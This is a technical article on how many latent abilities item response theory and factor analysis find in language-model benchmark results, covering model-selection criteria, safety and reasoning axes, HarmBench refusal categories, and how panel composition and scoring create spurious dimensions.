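|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −266,294 | 552,807 | 582,104 | **668,300** |
| 2 | −248,299 | 526,926 | **570,869** | 700,200 |
| 3 | −237,002 | 514,439 | 573,025 | 745,400 |
| 4 | −229,606 | **509,751** | 582,976 | 798,500 |

AIC keeps falling as abilities are added, the usual BIC (n = 134) is lowest at two abilities, and the recalculated BIC (n = 677,370) is lowest at one. Each new ability adds about 5,050 parameters. Per added parameter, the second ability lowers −2 log L by 7.1, the third by 4.5 and the fourth by 2.9. A criterion falls only when this improvement exceeds its penalty per parameter, which is 2 for AIC, 4.9 for the usual BIC and 13.4 for the recalculated BIC. The usual BIC therefore favors two abilities over three by a narrow margin, since the third ability's improvement of 4.5 is slightly below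 the penalty of 4.9.

The n in BIC is usually the number of language models, because one language model's answers are not independent observations. They all depend on the same abilities, and the likelihood averages over those abilities separately for each language model. Adding prompts also provides little evidence about the loadings of existing items, but it would increase the BIC penalty on those loadings if n were the number of responses.

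Chen and Li's criterion leads to the same conclusion. They designed it for joint estimation, which treats the abilities as parameters too, and for which they warn that AIC and BIC may be unsuitable. For a complete matrix with N test-takers and J items, the penalty per dimension is the larger of N and J multiplied by the logarithm of the smaller. Here that is 5,055 × ln(134), or about 24,760, nearly equal to BIC's penalty for the second ability with n = 134.

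Chen and Li prove that their criterion selects the correct number of factors as the numbers of test-takers and items both grow, provided every factor is strong enough to stand out from the noise. It can fail on small matrices. In simulations with three equally strong factors, it selected too many in 47 of 100 runs with 100 test-takers and 100 items, but in none with 200 of each. With 500 test-takers, 100 items and a weaker third factor, it selected too few in 10 of 100 runs, and in 98 when half the responses were missing. On data from a personality questionnaire with 824 respondents and 79 items, it selected three, the number of traits the questionnaire was designed to measure.

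BIC also assumes that the 134 language models are independent. As an extreme case, suppose they were 67 language models, each entered twice. Half of the log-likelihood would then come from duplicates. The real improvement from the second ability would be 3.6 per parameter, less than the correct penalty of ln(67) = 4.2, and one ability would have the lowest BIC. The actual set is much more varied, but it includes snapshots and size variants from the same developers, so the case for a second ability is somewhat weaker than the table suggests.

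### Predicting language models left out of the fit

An analyst can test the fit on held-out responses instead of penalizing the number of parameters. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* divided its language models into five groups. The researchers estimated the item parameters from four groups, calculated the probability of each language model's answer pattern in the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. They averaged this probability over a standard normal distribution of abilities rather than estimating the left-out language models' abilities, so they never used an answer to predict itself.

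*Double Cross Validation for the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* (2019) discusses an older procedure that lacks that precaution. The procedure leaves out a row when estimating the loadings, but then uses the whole row to estimate that row's factors. It overfits because each value is used to predict itself.

The held-out log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The table compares its gains with the gains in log-likelihood on the data used for fitting.

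| Added ability | Gain in the fit | Gain on left-out language models | Share that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 17,995 | 14,718 | 82% |
| Third | 11,297 | 6,794 | 60% |
| Fourth | 7,396 | 2,286 | 31% |

The gains per response are modest. Across 677,370 responses, the geometric mean of the probability that the fit gives to the actual response rises from 66.0% with one ability to 67.4%, 68.1% and then 68.4% as more abilities are added.

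The researchers interpret the shrinking gains as support for at least two abilities and a modest third. That is reasonable, but it depends on judging where the elbow is, much like reading a scree plot. The held-out log-likelihood is still highest at four abilities, and they did not try five. They argue that an out-of-sample criterion is necessary because AIC never stops improving, but the held-out log-likelihood also improves with each ability they add. The improvements are similar in size. AIC falls by 25,881, 12,487 and 4,688 as abilities are added, and the held-out gains, doubled to put them on the same scale, are 29,436, 13,588 and about 4,570.

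The study uses three factors throughout, including for its short tests, but it treats only "at least two" abilities as a robust finding. It lists among its limitations that it could not clearly decide between two and three.

### A flat curve on HarmBench

A second safety study found a curve with a very clear elbow. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal* fitted one to ten abilities to HarmBench alone, with 81 language models and 398 items. It hid a fifth of the individual responses, so each language model still had answers from which to estimate its abilities. This tests whether the fit can predict missing responses from language models already in the data, which is easier than predicting the responses of new ones.

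| Fit | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, 2PL | 0.470 |
| One ability, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One ability, 3PL | 0.322 |
| Two abilities, exploratory | 0.287 |
| Three to ten abilities, exploratory | 0.282–0.285 |
| Three abilities, confirmatory | 0.258 |

The second ability lowers the loss by 0.035 relative to the best one-ability fit. The drop from the one-ability 2PL in the first row is larger, at 0.183, but most of it has nothing to do with dimensions. The Rasch model, which also has one ability, achieves about three quarters of that improvement with fewer parameters, so the one-ability 2PL evidently fitted badly.

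The flat part of the curve is also ambiguous. The published AIC values imply that the log-likelihood on the training responses was −6,302 with two abilities and −6,380 with ten. At its optimum, a model with ten abilities would fit these responses at least as well as one with two, so the variational method apparently failed to use the extra dimensions. The curve would then be flat whether or not HarmBench contained more structure, which makes it weak evidence for the exact number of dimensions.

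How parameters are counted can also change the ranking. The study gave each item a separate difficulty for every ability, although only the combined effect of these difficulties changes a prediction. If they are all counted, the one-ability 3PL has a better BIC than the exploratory two-ability model (28,001 against 30,421). Counting one intercept per item instead would lower the two-ability model's BIC to about 26,400, making it the better of the two.

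The confirmatory fit predicts best because its labels leave only one loading per item to estimate. An exploratory fit with three abilities could make the same predictions, but it has to learn from 81 language models which loadings should be zero. Held-out loss therefore depends on the number of loadings estimated as well as the number of abilities. The study itself concludes only that one dimension is too few.

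On smaller benchmarks, the comparison may not be possible. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted models with two and three abilities to 15 benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and HumanEval, by drawing random samples from the posterior distribution. When independent runs agree, a statistic called R̂ is close to 1. With two abilities, the highest R̂ was below 1.1 for only one benchmark, and with three abilities, it was below 1.1 for two. Part of the disagreement between runs may come from rotation. The study didn't treat the multidimensional fits as stable estimates of difficulty.

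### The best number for prediction

Researchers who want only good predictions usually set aside part of the training data as a validation split, fit models with several values of D to the rest, and keep the value with the smallest prediction error on the split. They do not use the final test data to choose D.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo and colleagues chose between 2, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions in this way. This was sensible because they only wanted to estimate benchmark scores. But they did not test three or four dimensions. They also did not test one, so the procedure could not have shown that a benchmark measures a single ability.

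Later work sometimes sets the number of dimensions without comparing alternatives. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used the tinyBenchmarks method as a baseline and set the number to 10. That is harmless for a baseline, but their choice of 10 isn't evidence about language models.

Once a model has enough dimensions, adding more often makes little difference to its predictions. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering* (2023) simulated 1,000 people answering 60 items, each of which depended on one of three abilities. It fitted models with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 dimensions, with a penalty on large parameter values. The one-dimensional model predicted much worse than those with three or more dimensions, which all performed similarly. The two-dimensional model did slightly better than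 the one-dimensional model. Because the penalty limited the harm from unnecessary dimensions, an analyst who picked the model with the lowest error could easily end up with six or nine dimensions instead of three.

The number of dimensions that predicts best can even exceed any possible count of abilities. JE-IRT, by Yao and colleagues, predicted best with 256 dimensions, although it covered only 112 language models. An ordinary MIRT fit to 112 language models never needs more than 112 dimensions, because with that many it can give each one its own dimension and reproduce any set of predictions.

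A dimension improves prediction whenever it captures a pattern that recurs in the data, whatever the cause. The pattern may reflect an ability, a preference for option C, a lenient judge, or a set of nearly identical prompts. Extra dimensions can also compensate for a wrong formula. If language models often guess correctly and the formula has no guessing parameter, a second dimension may reduce the misfit.

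The opposite error, missing a real ability, can occur when the ability affects too few prompts. Suppose only 20 of the 5,055 safety prompts were in French, and proficiency in French affected no others. An exploratory fit would have to add a loading for every prompt, which would raise the BIC penalty by about 24,750 points. At best, the new ability would turn 50% predictions into certainties for all 134 language models on all 20 prompts, which would reduce −2 log L by 2 × 20 × 134 × ln(2), or about 3,700 points. Selecting dimensions by BIC would therefore leave out the ability even though it was real. Even in this best case, at least 134 French prompts would be needed to offset the penalty.

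A confirmatory fit that added loadings only for the 20 French prompts would incur a penalty of about 98 points for them and could easily detect the ability. But the analyst would have to suspect beforehand that French mattered.

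## Which abilities have been found

Researchers who fit IRT models to individual items have mostly reported one to three broad abilities. Their lists differ, partly because researchers can find an ability only if some of their items require it and the language models they test differ in it.

### Reasoning and safety

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, applies MIRT to the answers of 100 open-weight language models to more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of these are standard tests of general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety suite Ai2 uses for its Olmo 3 models. Without information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, the fit produced one dimension that corresponds to the reasoning benchmarks and another that corresponds to most of the safety benchmarks. The same two dimensions appeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from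 scratch.

The table shows how strongly each estimated ability correlates with the scores on ten of the benchmarks, across the 100 language models.

| Benchmark | Usual purpose | Reasoning ability | Safety ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
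| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

HarmBench scores have a correlation of −0.90 with the safety axis, although a high score means safe behavior. The correlation is negative because the axis evidently runs from safe to unsafe. The sign of an axis is arbitrary, and reversing this one would change the correlation to 0.90 for HarmBench and from −0.21 to 0.21 for MMLU-Pro.

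The correlation for WMDP is −0.89 because of how the safety suite scores it. WMDP asks about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the suite gives credit for failing or refusing to answer, so language models that know more score lower. With ordinary scoring the correlation would be 0.89, higher than for GPQA or MATH. Reversing the reasoning axis would also make it positive, but the correlation for MMLU-Pro would become negative, so the two would still have opposite signs.

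BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, also behaves like a reasoning benchmark. One item, about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, is meant to reveal age bias. To answer it correctly, a model also has to keep track of who is who and draw conclusions only from the evidence given. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect poor comprehension as well as prejudice.

Because every item has its own loadings, Ai2 could also compare items within a benchmark. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that test whether a language model refuses too much. The harmful requests load on the safety ability, while the harmless ones load more on reasoning, perhaps because recognizing that they are harmless takes some understanding. The harmless requests are only a ninth of the benchmark, so its average score still tracks safety. XSTest is split evenly between the two kinds of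 request, and its average correlates about equally strongly with both abilities. In HarmBench, most items load on the safety ability, but requests for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", load on it much less.

The finding of two abilities depends a good deal on the choice of benchmarks. An analyst who combines six reasoning benchmarks with ten safety benchmarks should expect the largest contrast to be between those groups, and Ai2 notes that another mix could produce other abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzed only safety benchmarks and kept three factors.

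Two dimensions also leave some scores largely unexplained. The reasoning ability accounts for about 45% of the variation in MuSR scores (0.67²), and the safety ability adds almost nothing. The rest may be noise, or it may reflect a third ability that the fit doesn't include. The correlations at the top of the table are high partly because Ai2 estimated the abilities from the same answers that make up the scores. Getting the same result twice from the same answers suggests that the fitting procedure is stable, but it doesn't show that newer language models would produce the same two abilities, since all 100 models in the data date from March 2025 or earlier.

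### Kinds of refusal within HarmBench

The copyright items also stand apart in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an October 2026 audit of HarmBench. The researchers asked whether a single attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain the results in HELM Safety, the safety section of Stanford's evaluation suite. They started with four datasets, but three had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyze. The average on HarmBench was 67%. A response passed only if two language models both gave it the top grade on a five-point scale.

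Besides the exploratory fits, two confirmatory fits used HarmBench's own categories. The first has three abilities: one for the 199 direct requests, one for the 99 requests that include a longer context, and one for the 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The second has seven, one for each type of harm, such as cybercrime, misinformation or copyright violation.

The seven-ability fit predicted held-out responses best, with a loss of 0.255, compared with 0.258 for the three-ability fit. The difference is half the standard deviation across the five random splits of the data, so the two are practically tied. Both did better than every exploratory or one-ability fit. AIC and BIC both favor the three-ability fit.

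In the three-ability fit, the abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79. The copyright ability correlates at 0.45 with the ability for direct requests and 0.60 with the one for contextual requests. The researchers attribute these weaker correlations to memorization. A language model that hasn't memorized a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, so it passes the item even if it has no tendency to refuse.

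The copyright category contains the same 100 items in both classifications, so those items alone might explain the success of either fit. The researchers removed them and compared one ability with two. Separating direct from contextual requests still lowered the loss in all five splits, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. With the copyright items included, the three-ability fit had a loss 0.064 lower than the best one-ability fit. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating copyright from the other categories. The small remaining gain does not necessarily mean that there are two kinds of refusal. It could, for example, arise because contextual requests take more reading, and the researchers do not claim to have established two distinct attributes.

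A second test used the developer of each language model, which is not recorded in the response matrix. If one refusal ability explains all the responses, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same estimated ability should be equally likely to pass any given item. Psychometricians call a violation of this rule differential item functioning. The researchers found it on 13 of the 398 items, but on only one when they matched the language models separately on direct, contextual and copyright ability.

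One would expect this pattern if the two developers' language models had similar totals but different strengths. However, 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models are too few for strong evidence. The narrower ability estimates also come from the same items being tested, so they can absorb a real difference between the developers, which would then not show up in the comparison.

### Three abilities in metabench

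The reasoning and knowledge benchmarks can also split into separate abilities. Huang and Gu applied their joint estimation method to metabench, a selection of 858 items from six popular benchmarks, using complete answers from 5,055 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. (The match with the 5,055 safety prompts in the previous section is a coincidence.) They chose three abilities because the resulting structure stayed stable and interpretable across random splits of the data, and then applied a varimax rotation.

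| Benchmark | What the items ask for | Items | Ability with the strongest loadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solving arithmetic word problems | 237 | Quantitative reasoning |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 93 | Procedural commonsense |
| WinoGrande | Resolving an ambiguous reference | 133 | Procedural commonsense |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 154 | Misconception resistance |
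| ARC | School science | 145 | None named |
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 96 | None named |

These abilities correspond to differences between benchmarks, which makes them easy to name but hard to interpret. GSM8K differs from the other five in content, but it is also the only one where the language model writes out an answer instead of choosing between options, so the "quantitative reasoning" axis could reflect either difference or both. Misconception resistance is based mainly on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, so it could be a general tendency to be truthful or something specific to the way its questions are posed.

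ARC and MMLU supply 28% of the items, but Huang and Gu's interpretation doesn't assign them a separate ability. These items may draw on several of the three abilities. Varimax makes a general factor harder to find because it favors simple structure and keeps the abilities uncorrelated, which divides whatever all the items have in common among the three.

The estimates of these abilities do little to rank the best language models. For each ability, Huang and Gu calculated confidence intervals for the ranks of the five language models with the highest estimates. All of these intervals include first place, and many cover dozens or even hundreds of positions. With 858 items, the fit distinguishes GSM8K from TruthfulQA much better than it distinguishes the leading language models from one another.

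### Subject labels

Many exams for language models report a separate score for each subject. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts, has eight subject categories, from mathematics to the humanities. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) examines whether these categories correspond to separate abilities.

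They started with 37 language models and the 513 multiple-choice items that need no images. After dropping language models with too many missing answers and 85 items that nobody solved, they had 29 language models and 428 items. That is too few language models for an ordinary confirmatory factor analysis, so they calculated four simpler statistics:

- **Clustering.** Each item is a point whose position depends on which language models solved it. The statistic is the share of the variation in the first three principal components that the subject labels explain.
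- **Leftover correlations.** A 2PL fit predicts how strongly any two items should correlate. The statistic compares what is left over for pairs within a subject with what is left over for pairs from different subjects, in units of standard deviations.
- **Subject rankings.** For every pair of subjects, Sharma and colleagues correlated the rankings of the language models by accuracy, then took the median.
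- **Subject abilities.** They fitted a separate 2PL to each of the four largest subjects and correlated the resulting abilities with overall ability. The statistic is the lowest of the four correlations.

These numbers need a baseline, because noise makes subjects look somewhat different even when there is only one ability. Sharma and colleagues simulated hundreds of response matrices of the same size, using the item parameters from the real data and a single ability. They also simulated matrices in which groups of subjects depended on two or three correlated abilities, to see how often each statistic would detect the additional abilities.

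| Statistic | Real data | Average with one ability | One-ability simulations at least as extreme | Detection if abilities correlate at 0.8 | Detection if they correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3.5% | 3.1% | 25% | 79% | 33–37% |
| Leftover correlations | 0.016 | 0.006 | 35% | 55–72% | 26–37% |
| Subject rankings | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6% | 26–31% | 13–14% |
| Subject abilities | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36% | 17–21% | 9–12% |

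Three of the four statistics are what a single ability would produce. The first is the most informative, because it would have detected abilities with a correlation of 0.8 about four times out of five. Clearly distinct abilities for, say, the sciences and the humanities are therefore unlikely. All four statistics would usually have failed to detect abilities that correlate at 0.9. In the MMLU analysis by Xie and colleagues, high school mathematics correlated at 0.92 with general ability, and the median subject at 0.99. Differences of that size could easily exist in Humanity's Last Exam without showing up in the answers of 29 language models.

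The last row of the table shows why a high correlation between subject scores is poor evidence for a single ability. The 0.81 is almost exactly what one ability would produce with this much noise, but if there were separate abilities correlated at 0.8, the statistic would detect more than one only about one time in five.

The subject rankings, however, agree much less than a single ability predicts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even after correcting for the four statistics that Sharma and colleagues tried (4 × 0.6% = 2.4%). They conclude that the subjects do not behave as separate abilities, although rankings shift somewhat between subjects. But the median agreement of 0.43 is typical of abilities that correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6, and the clustering statistic would almost certainly have detected such abilities. Neither the single-ability simulations nor those with separate abilities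 reproduce the whole pattern.

The real rankings could look inconsistent even if the language models differ in only a single ability, because of how that ability is distributed. In the real data, the middle 80% of models have abilities between −1.14 and −0.26, and a few are far outside that range. The simulations drew abilities from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. If the outliers made that distribution wider than the crowded middle of the real one, the simulated models would be easier to rank and their rankings would agree too well.

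The result also covers only about a fifth of the exam. Mathematics makes up 41% of the full set but only 78 of the 428 items here, since most of its questions require a written answer. The language models solved 17% of the items on average, and because the questions are multiple-choice, some of those successes must have been lucky guesses, which aren't evidence of ability in any subject. Statistics based on the subject labels also can't detect an ability that applies across subjects, such as skill at eliminating wrong options.

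Takayama and Shimizu studied whether each of MMLU's 57 subjects measures one thing. They fitted a separate scale to every subject, using the probabilities that about 6,480 language models gave to the correct options and right-or-wrong answers from 79 models. Both groups included the same 22 models. They then looked at the correlations between the items in each subject. The table gives the share of variance in each of the first two principal components. The second share was calculated from their published ratios. The last column is the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR), roughly the typical gap between the observed correlations and those that a single factor predicts.

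| Subject | Items | First component | Second component | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school psychology | 491 | 64% | 5% | 0.070 |
| High school government and politics | 159 | 63% | 6% | 0.075 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 28% | 8% | 0.138 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 21% | 11% | 0.172 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 26% | 15% | 0.188 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 36% | 14% | 0.197 |

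A single factor describes psychology and government well, but it does much worse in abstract algebra, where the second component explains 15% of the variance. That component is not just noise, because in uncorrelated data of the same size no component would explain much more than 1%.

The second component may not be a second mathematical ability either. The average discrimination in abstract algebra is 0.17, compared with 1.93 in government and politics, which suggests that many of the language models could barely do the problems. A model that can't solve a problem still has to divide its probability between A, B, C and D. If it favours C, it will give a high probability to the correct answer whenever that is C. Other models favour other letters, so items with the same correct letter will correlate. Comparing the second component with the answer key would show whether this has happened.

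How researchers record the responses also affects these percentages. Takayama and Shimizu simulated answers to 100 items that depended on only one ability. The first component explained 49% of the variance when they recorded answers as right or wrong and 100% when they recorded exact probabilities. Sample size also matters. For the same high school psychology items, the SRMR was 0.070 with the probability data but 0.459 with the right-or-wrong answers, which were available for only 79 language models.

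A good one-factor fit within each subject doesn't show that the subjects measure separate abilities, because the psychology and government questions could all measure the same one.

### Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Earlier studies applied factor analysis to whole-benchmark scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 language models on 27 HELM tasks and found three moderately correlated factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling, meaning the prediction of ordinary text. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as one might expect with only two more language models than tasks. Even so, BBQ loaded on the reasoning factor with the mathematics tasks, and Ai2's results three years later also grouped it with mathematics. TruthfulQA loaded on the reasoning factor too, although it has an axis almost to itself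 in Huang and Gu's analysis. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* analyzed 591 language models on 12 tests. The researchers expected four specific abilities under a general one: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialized knowledge, and reading and writing. That model failed because it gave two of the four abilities negative variances, which are impossible. The remaining factors were the general one, with about 66% of the variance, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading combined.

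More recent scores look even more one-dimensional. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied parallel analysis to the results of 156 language models on ten benchmarks from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, and retained a single factor. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. Other tests might measure something different. In the same paper, scores on a set of visual pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, although this result comes from no more than ten language models.

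Averaging items into a score removes much of the structure that the item-level studies are designed to find. Suppose two benchmarks each consist half of arithmetic items and half of French items, and that the two abilities are unrelated. A language model that solves 80% of the items in one subject and 40% in the other scores 60% on both benchmarks, whichever subject it is better at.

| Language model | Arithmetic items | French items | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
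|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Good at arithmetic | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Good at French | 40% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Good at neither | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The two benchmark scores are always equal, so they correlate perfectly. A factor analysis of them therefore finds one factor that explains all the variance, even though the items depend on two unrelated abilities. Adding more benchmarks with the same mixture of abilities would only make the single factor look better supported.

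The same thing happens on a smaller scale in HarmBench. Its total score correlates at 0.90 with safety once the axis is reversed, even though a quarter of its items are about copyright and behave differently. A factor analysis of totals alone cannot separate the copyright items from the rest. It can still find differences between benchmarks, often more easily than an item-level analysis, because averaging over hundreds of items cancels most of the noise.

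That cancellation also inflates the share of variance that a general factor explains. If ten benchmarks have 300 items each, and two items correlate at 0.10 within a benchmark and 0.08 across benchmarks, the first principal component of the 3,000 items explains about 8% of their variance. The benchmark averages, however, correlate at 0.78, and their first component explains 80%. A general factor can therefore explain 75% of the variance in ten benchmark scores even when the largest component of the item-level data explains less than 10%.

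## How the choice of language models and scoring changes the dimensions

A dimension describes how the tested language models differ from one another, so testing a different set of models can change it, even if the items stay the same. Scoring can also change the dimensions, because anything that raises or lowers many scores together can look like an ability.

### Range, release date and size

Suppose a language model's score on each of five benchmarks is its overall capability plus a part specific to that benchmark. The specific parts are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then the variance of overall capability divided by the sum of that variance and 1.

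| Panel | Standard deviation of overall capability | Correlation between benchmarks | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small to very large language models | 2 | 4 / 5 = 0.80 | 84% |
| Language models of similar strength | 0.5 | 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20 | 36% |

The benchmarks work the same way in both rows, and only the spread of the models' overall capability differs. IRT fits usually set the standard deviation of ability to 1, so the loadings on overall capability would be a quarter as large in the narrow panel as in the other.

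*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows advice to use at least ten language models with a range of performance when comparing benchmarks. Following this advice makes the comparison more reliable, but a wider range of performance also raises the agreement between benchmarks, which is what the comparison is meant to measure.

A panel also covers a wider range of ability when its language models were released years apart, because newer ones tend to be better at everything. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate across several years of releases even if they are unrelated among language models of the same age. Krakauer (2026) examined this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using published scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

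| Language models | Number | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same, after removing a linear trend in release date | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 only | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 only | 7 | 77% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to developers specializing, and argues that the time trend within each period is negligible. However, the first period is about twice as long as the second, and its models range from Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19, to Claude 3 Opus. A narrower range of capability in the second period could also explain the fall. If all pairs of benchmarks correlate equally, 92% and 77% correspond to correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. In the example above, reducing the standard deviation of overall capability from 3 to 1.5 would lower the correlation from 0.90 to 0.69 without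 any specialization.

For the period after September 2024, the first component explains only 64% of the variance in four benchmarks, but this figure comes from four language models. In Krakauer's shuffled data, where the benchmarks are unrelated, the first component exceeds 64% one time in twenty with seven language models, and it would do so more often with four. Parallel analysis did not retain a second factor in any panel large enough to test.

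The Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tests whether the general factor is a stand-in for model size, using the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 BBH tasks. Removing the part of each score that parameter count predicts lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. It also lowered the first eigenvalue from 11.7 to 9.3, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but a large general factor remains after this adjustment.

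The thesis goes further and calls the general factor illusory. In a factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share, and parameter count explained 47% of the differences between language models on that factor. A second analysis that included size produced three main factors instead, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But it also corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds. The conversion alone, without size, gave nearly the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale was enough to break up the dominant factor.

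A factor that tracks model size can also be a real ability, since larger language models may be better at most things. But the share of variance it explains depends on how many sizes the analyst included, so a figure such as 72% reflects the choice of models as much as the tasks.

### Relatives in the panel

Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model give many of the same answers, so the second adds little information to the response matrix. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both get an item wrong. The rate was substantially higher for pairs with the same developer or base architecture. It was also higher among more accurate language models, so removing related models doesn't make the remaining ones fully independent.

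Suppose a panel of 100 language models consists of 20 unrelated models, each in five almost identical versions, and scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.25 across the panel. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 1% if it treats all 100 models as independent, but about 29% if it uses a sample size of 20.

Parallel analysis goes wrong in the same way. Shuffling each column breaks up the families, so the cutoffs assume 100 independent language models. With 20 unrelated benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue would be around 2 in the shuffled data, but the families would push it above 3 in the real table. The analyst would then keep dimensions that arose by chance. Held-out tests are also vulnerable, because if the analyst assigns language models to groups at random, a version in the test group will usually have other members of its family in the training group.

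A large family of related models can also produce a dimension by itself. If 30 of 100 language models descend from one base model that happens to be good at French, the difference between them and the other 70 may look like strong evidence for a French ability, even though that evidence comes from a single lineage.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) removed the most similar language models before fitting. They kept 114 models, no two of which had patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, and they acknowledge that the effective number of independent test-takers is still below 114.

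This filter is easy to apply but imprecise, because rows also correlate when items differ in difficulty. If language models solve half the items 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, two unrelated language models will have a correlation of 0.81, and the filter will drop one of them. The filter can also keep two related language models if training has made their responses different enough. Information about base models and developers, where available, would help with both problems.

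### Scoring that imitates an ability

When an item's answer key is wrong, the strongest language models tend to give the true answer and are marked wrong. Weaker models spread their guesses and sometimes match the key, so the chance of being marked correct falls as ability rises. Several such items will correlate positively with one another and negatively with the rest of the test, as items measuring a separate ability might.

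Land and Bikel searched 19,164 items from seven benchmarks for ones where the chance of matching the answer key falls as ability rises. They fitted the four-parameter formula to each item twice, setting the maximum chance of success to 1 in one fit and to 0 in the other. Setting it to 0 produces a curve that falls towards zero as ability rises. This falling curve fitted better for 874 items, about 5% of the total. In RM-Bench, a test of systems that judge answers, it fitted better for 32% of the hard chat items. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 most suspicious items and found that, excluding questions of taste, 95% had the wrong key.

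The one-ability fit also predicted hidden responses worst in the subsets with the most suspected errors (a rank correlation of 0.75). Land and Bikel did not fit a second ability, but one could have accounted for some of that misfit. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which is trained to rate answers, would probably have scored very high on it, because it agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar systems. It may have seen the benchmark's labels in training. The method can also flag a correct key when strong language models all choose the same wrong option, so someone still has to check each flagged item.

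A stricter automatic judge makes items harder, which changes their intercepts but doesn't add a dimension. A dimension can appear if the judge's strictness depends on something else that varies between language models, such as the length of their answers, because this affects the scores on all the items it judges.

*ARE-bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on research work, had a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model judge the same 9,874 checklist items, and they agreed on 93%. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, Qwen passed the item and DeepSeek failed it. The disagreements were therefore far from random, but changing the judge mainly swapped language models that were next to each other in the ranking, so most of the difference seems to be that DeepSeek is stricter overall.

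Independent random changes in scores weaken the correlations between items, so they make a real ability harder to find, whereas a shared preference can create a false one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports how often scores changed when the same language models received the same prompts more than once. The score changed on a median of 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer, which uses a classifier as the judge, and on 25% of items on TruthfulQA, where the judge measures similarity to reference answers and applies a threshold. Some of these changes occurred because the language models gave different answers.

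Many scoring scripts record a zero when a language model reaches its output limit before answering or the connection fails. Suppose 20% of the models in a panel give no answer to either of two long items, and the rest solve each item 60% of the time, independently. Scores on the two items will have a correlation of 0.23, even though the items measure no common ability. With many long items, the tendency to finish an answer would become a dimension.

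Dropping incomplete rows avoids this but shrinks the panel. This happened in the study of Humanity's Last Exam and in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which lost about a fifth of its panel to missing judge scores. If judges fail more often on unusual answers, dropping rows also makes the panel of language models less varied.

Luo and colleagues found that BBH items within a task often ended up close together on a fitted map when they had the same correct answer. The two-dimensional map places 1,348 language models alongside all the items. The fit starts from the Rasch model and lowers a language model's chance of success on an item the farther apart they are. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (all ten nearest neighbors have the same correct answer), yes/no items scored 0.96 and lettered multiple-choice items 0.37.

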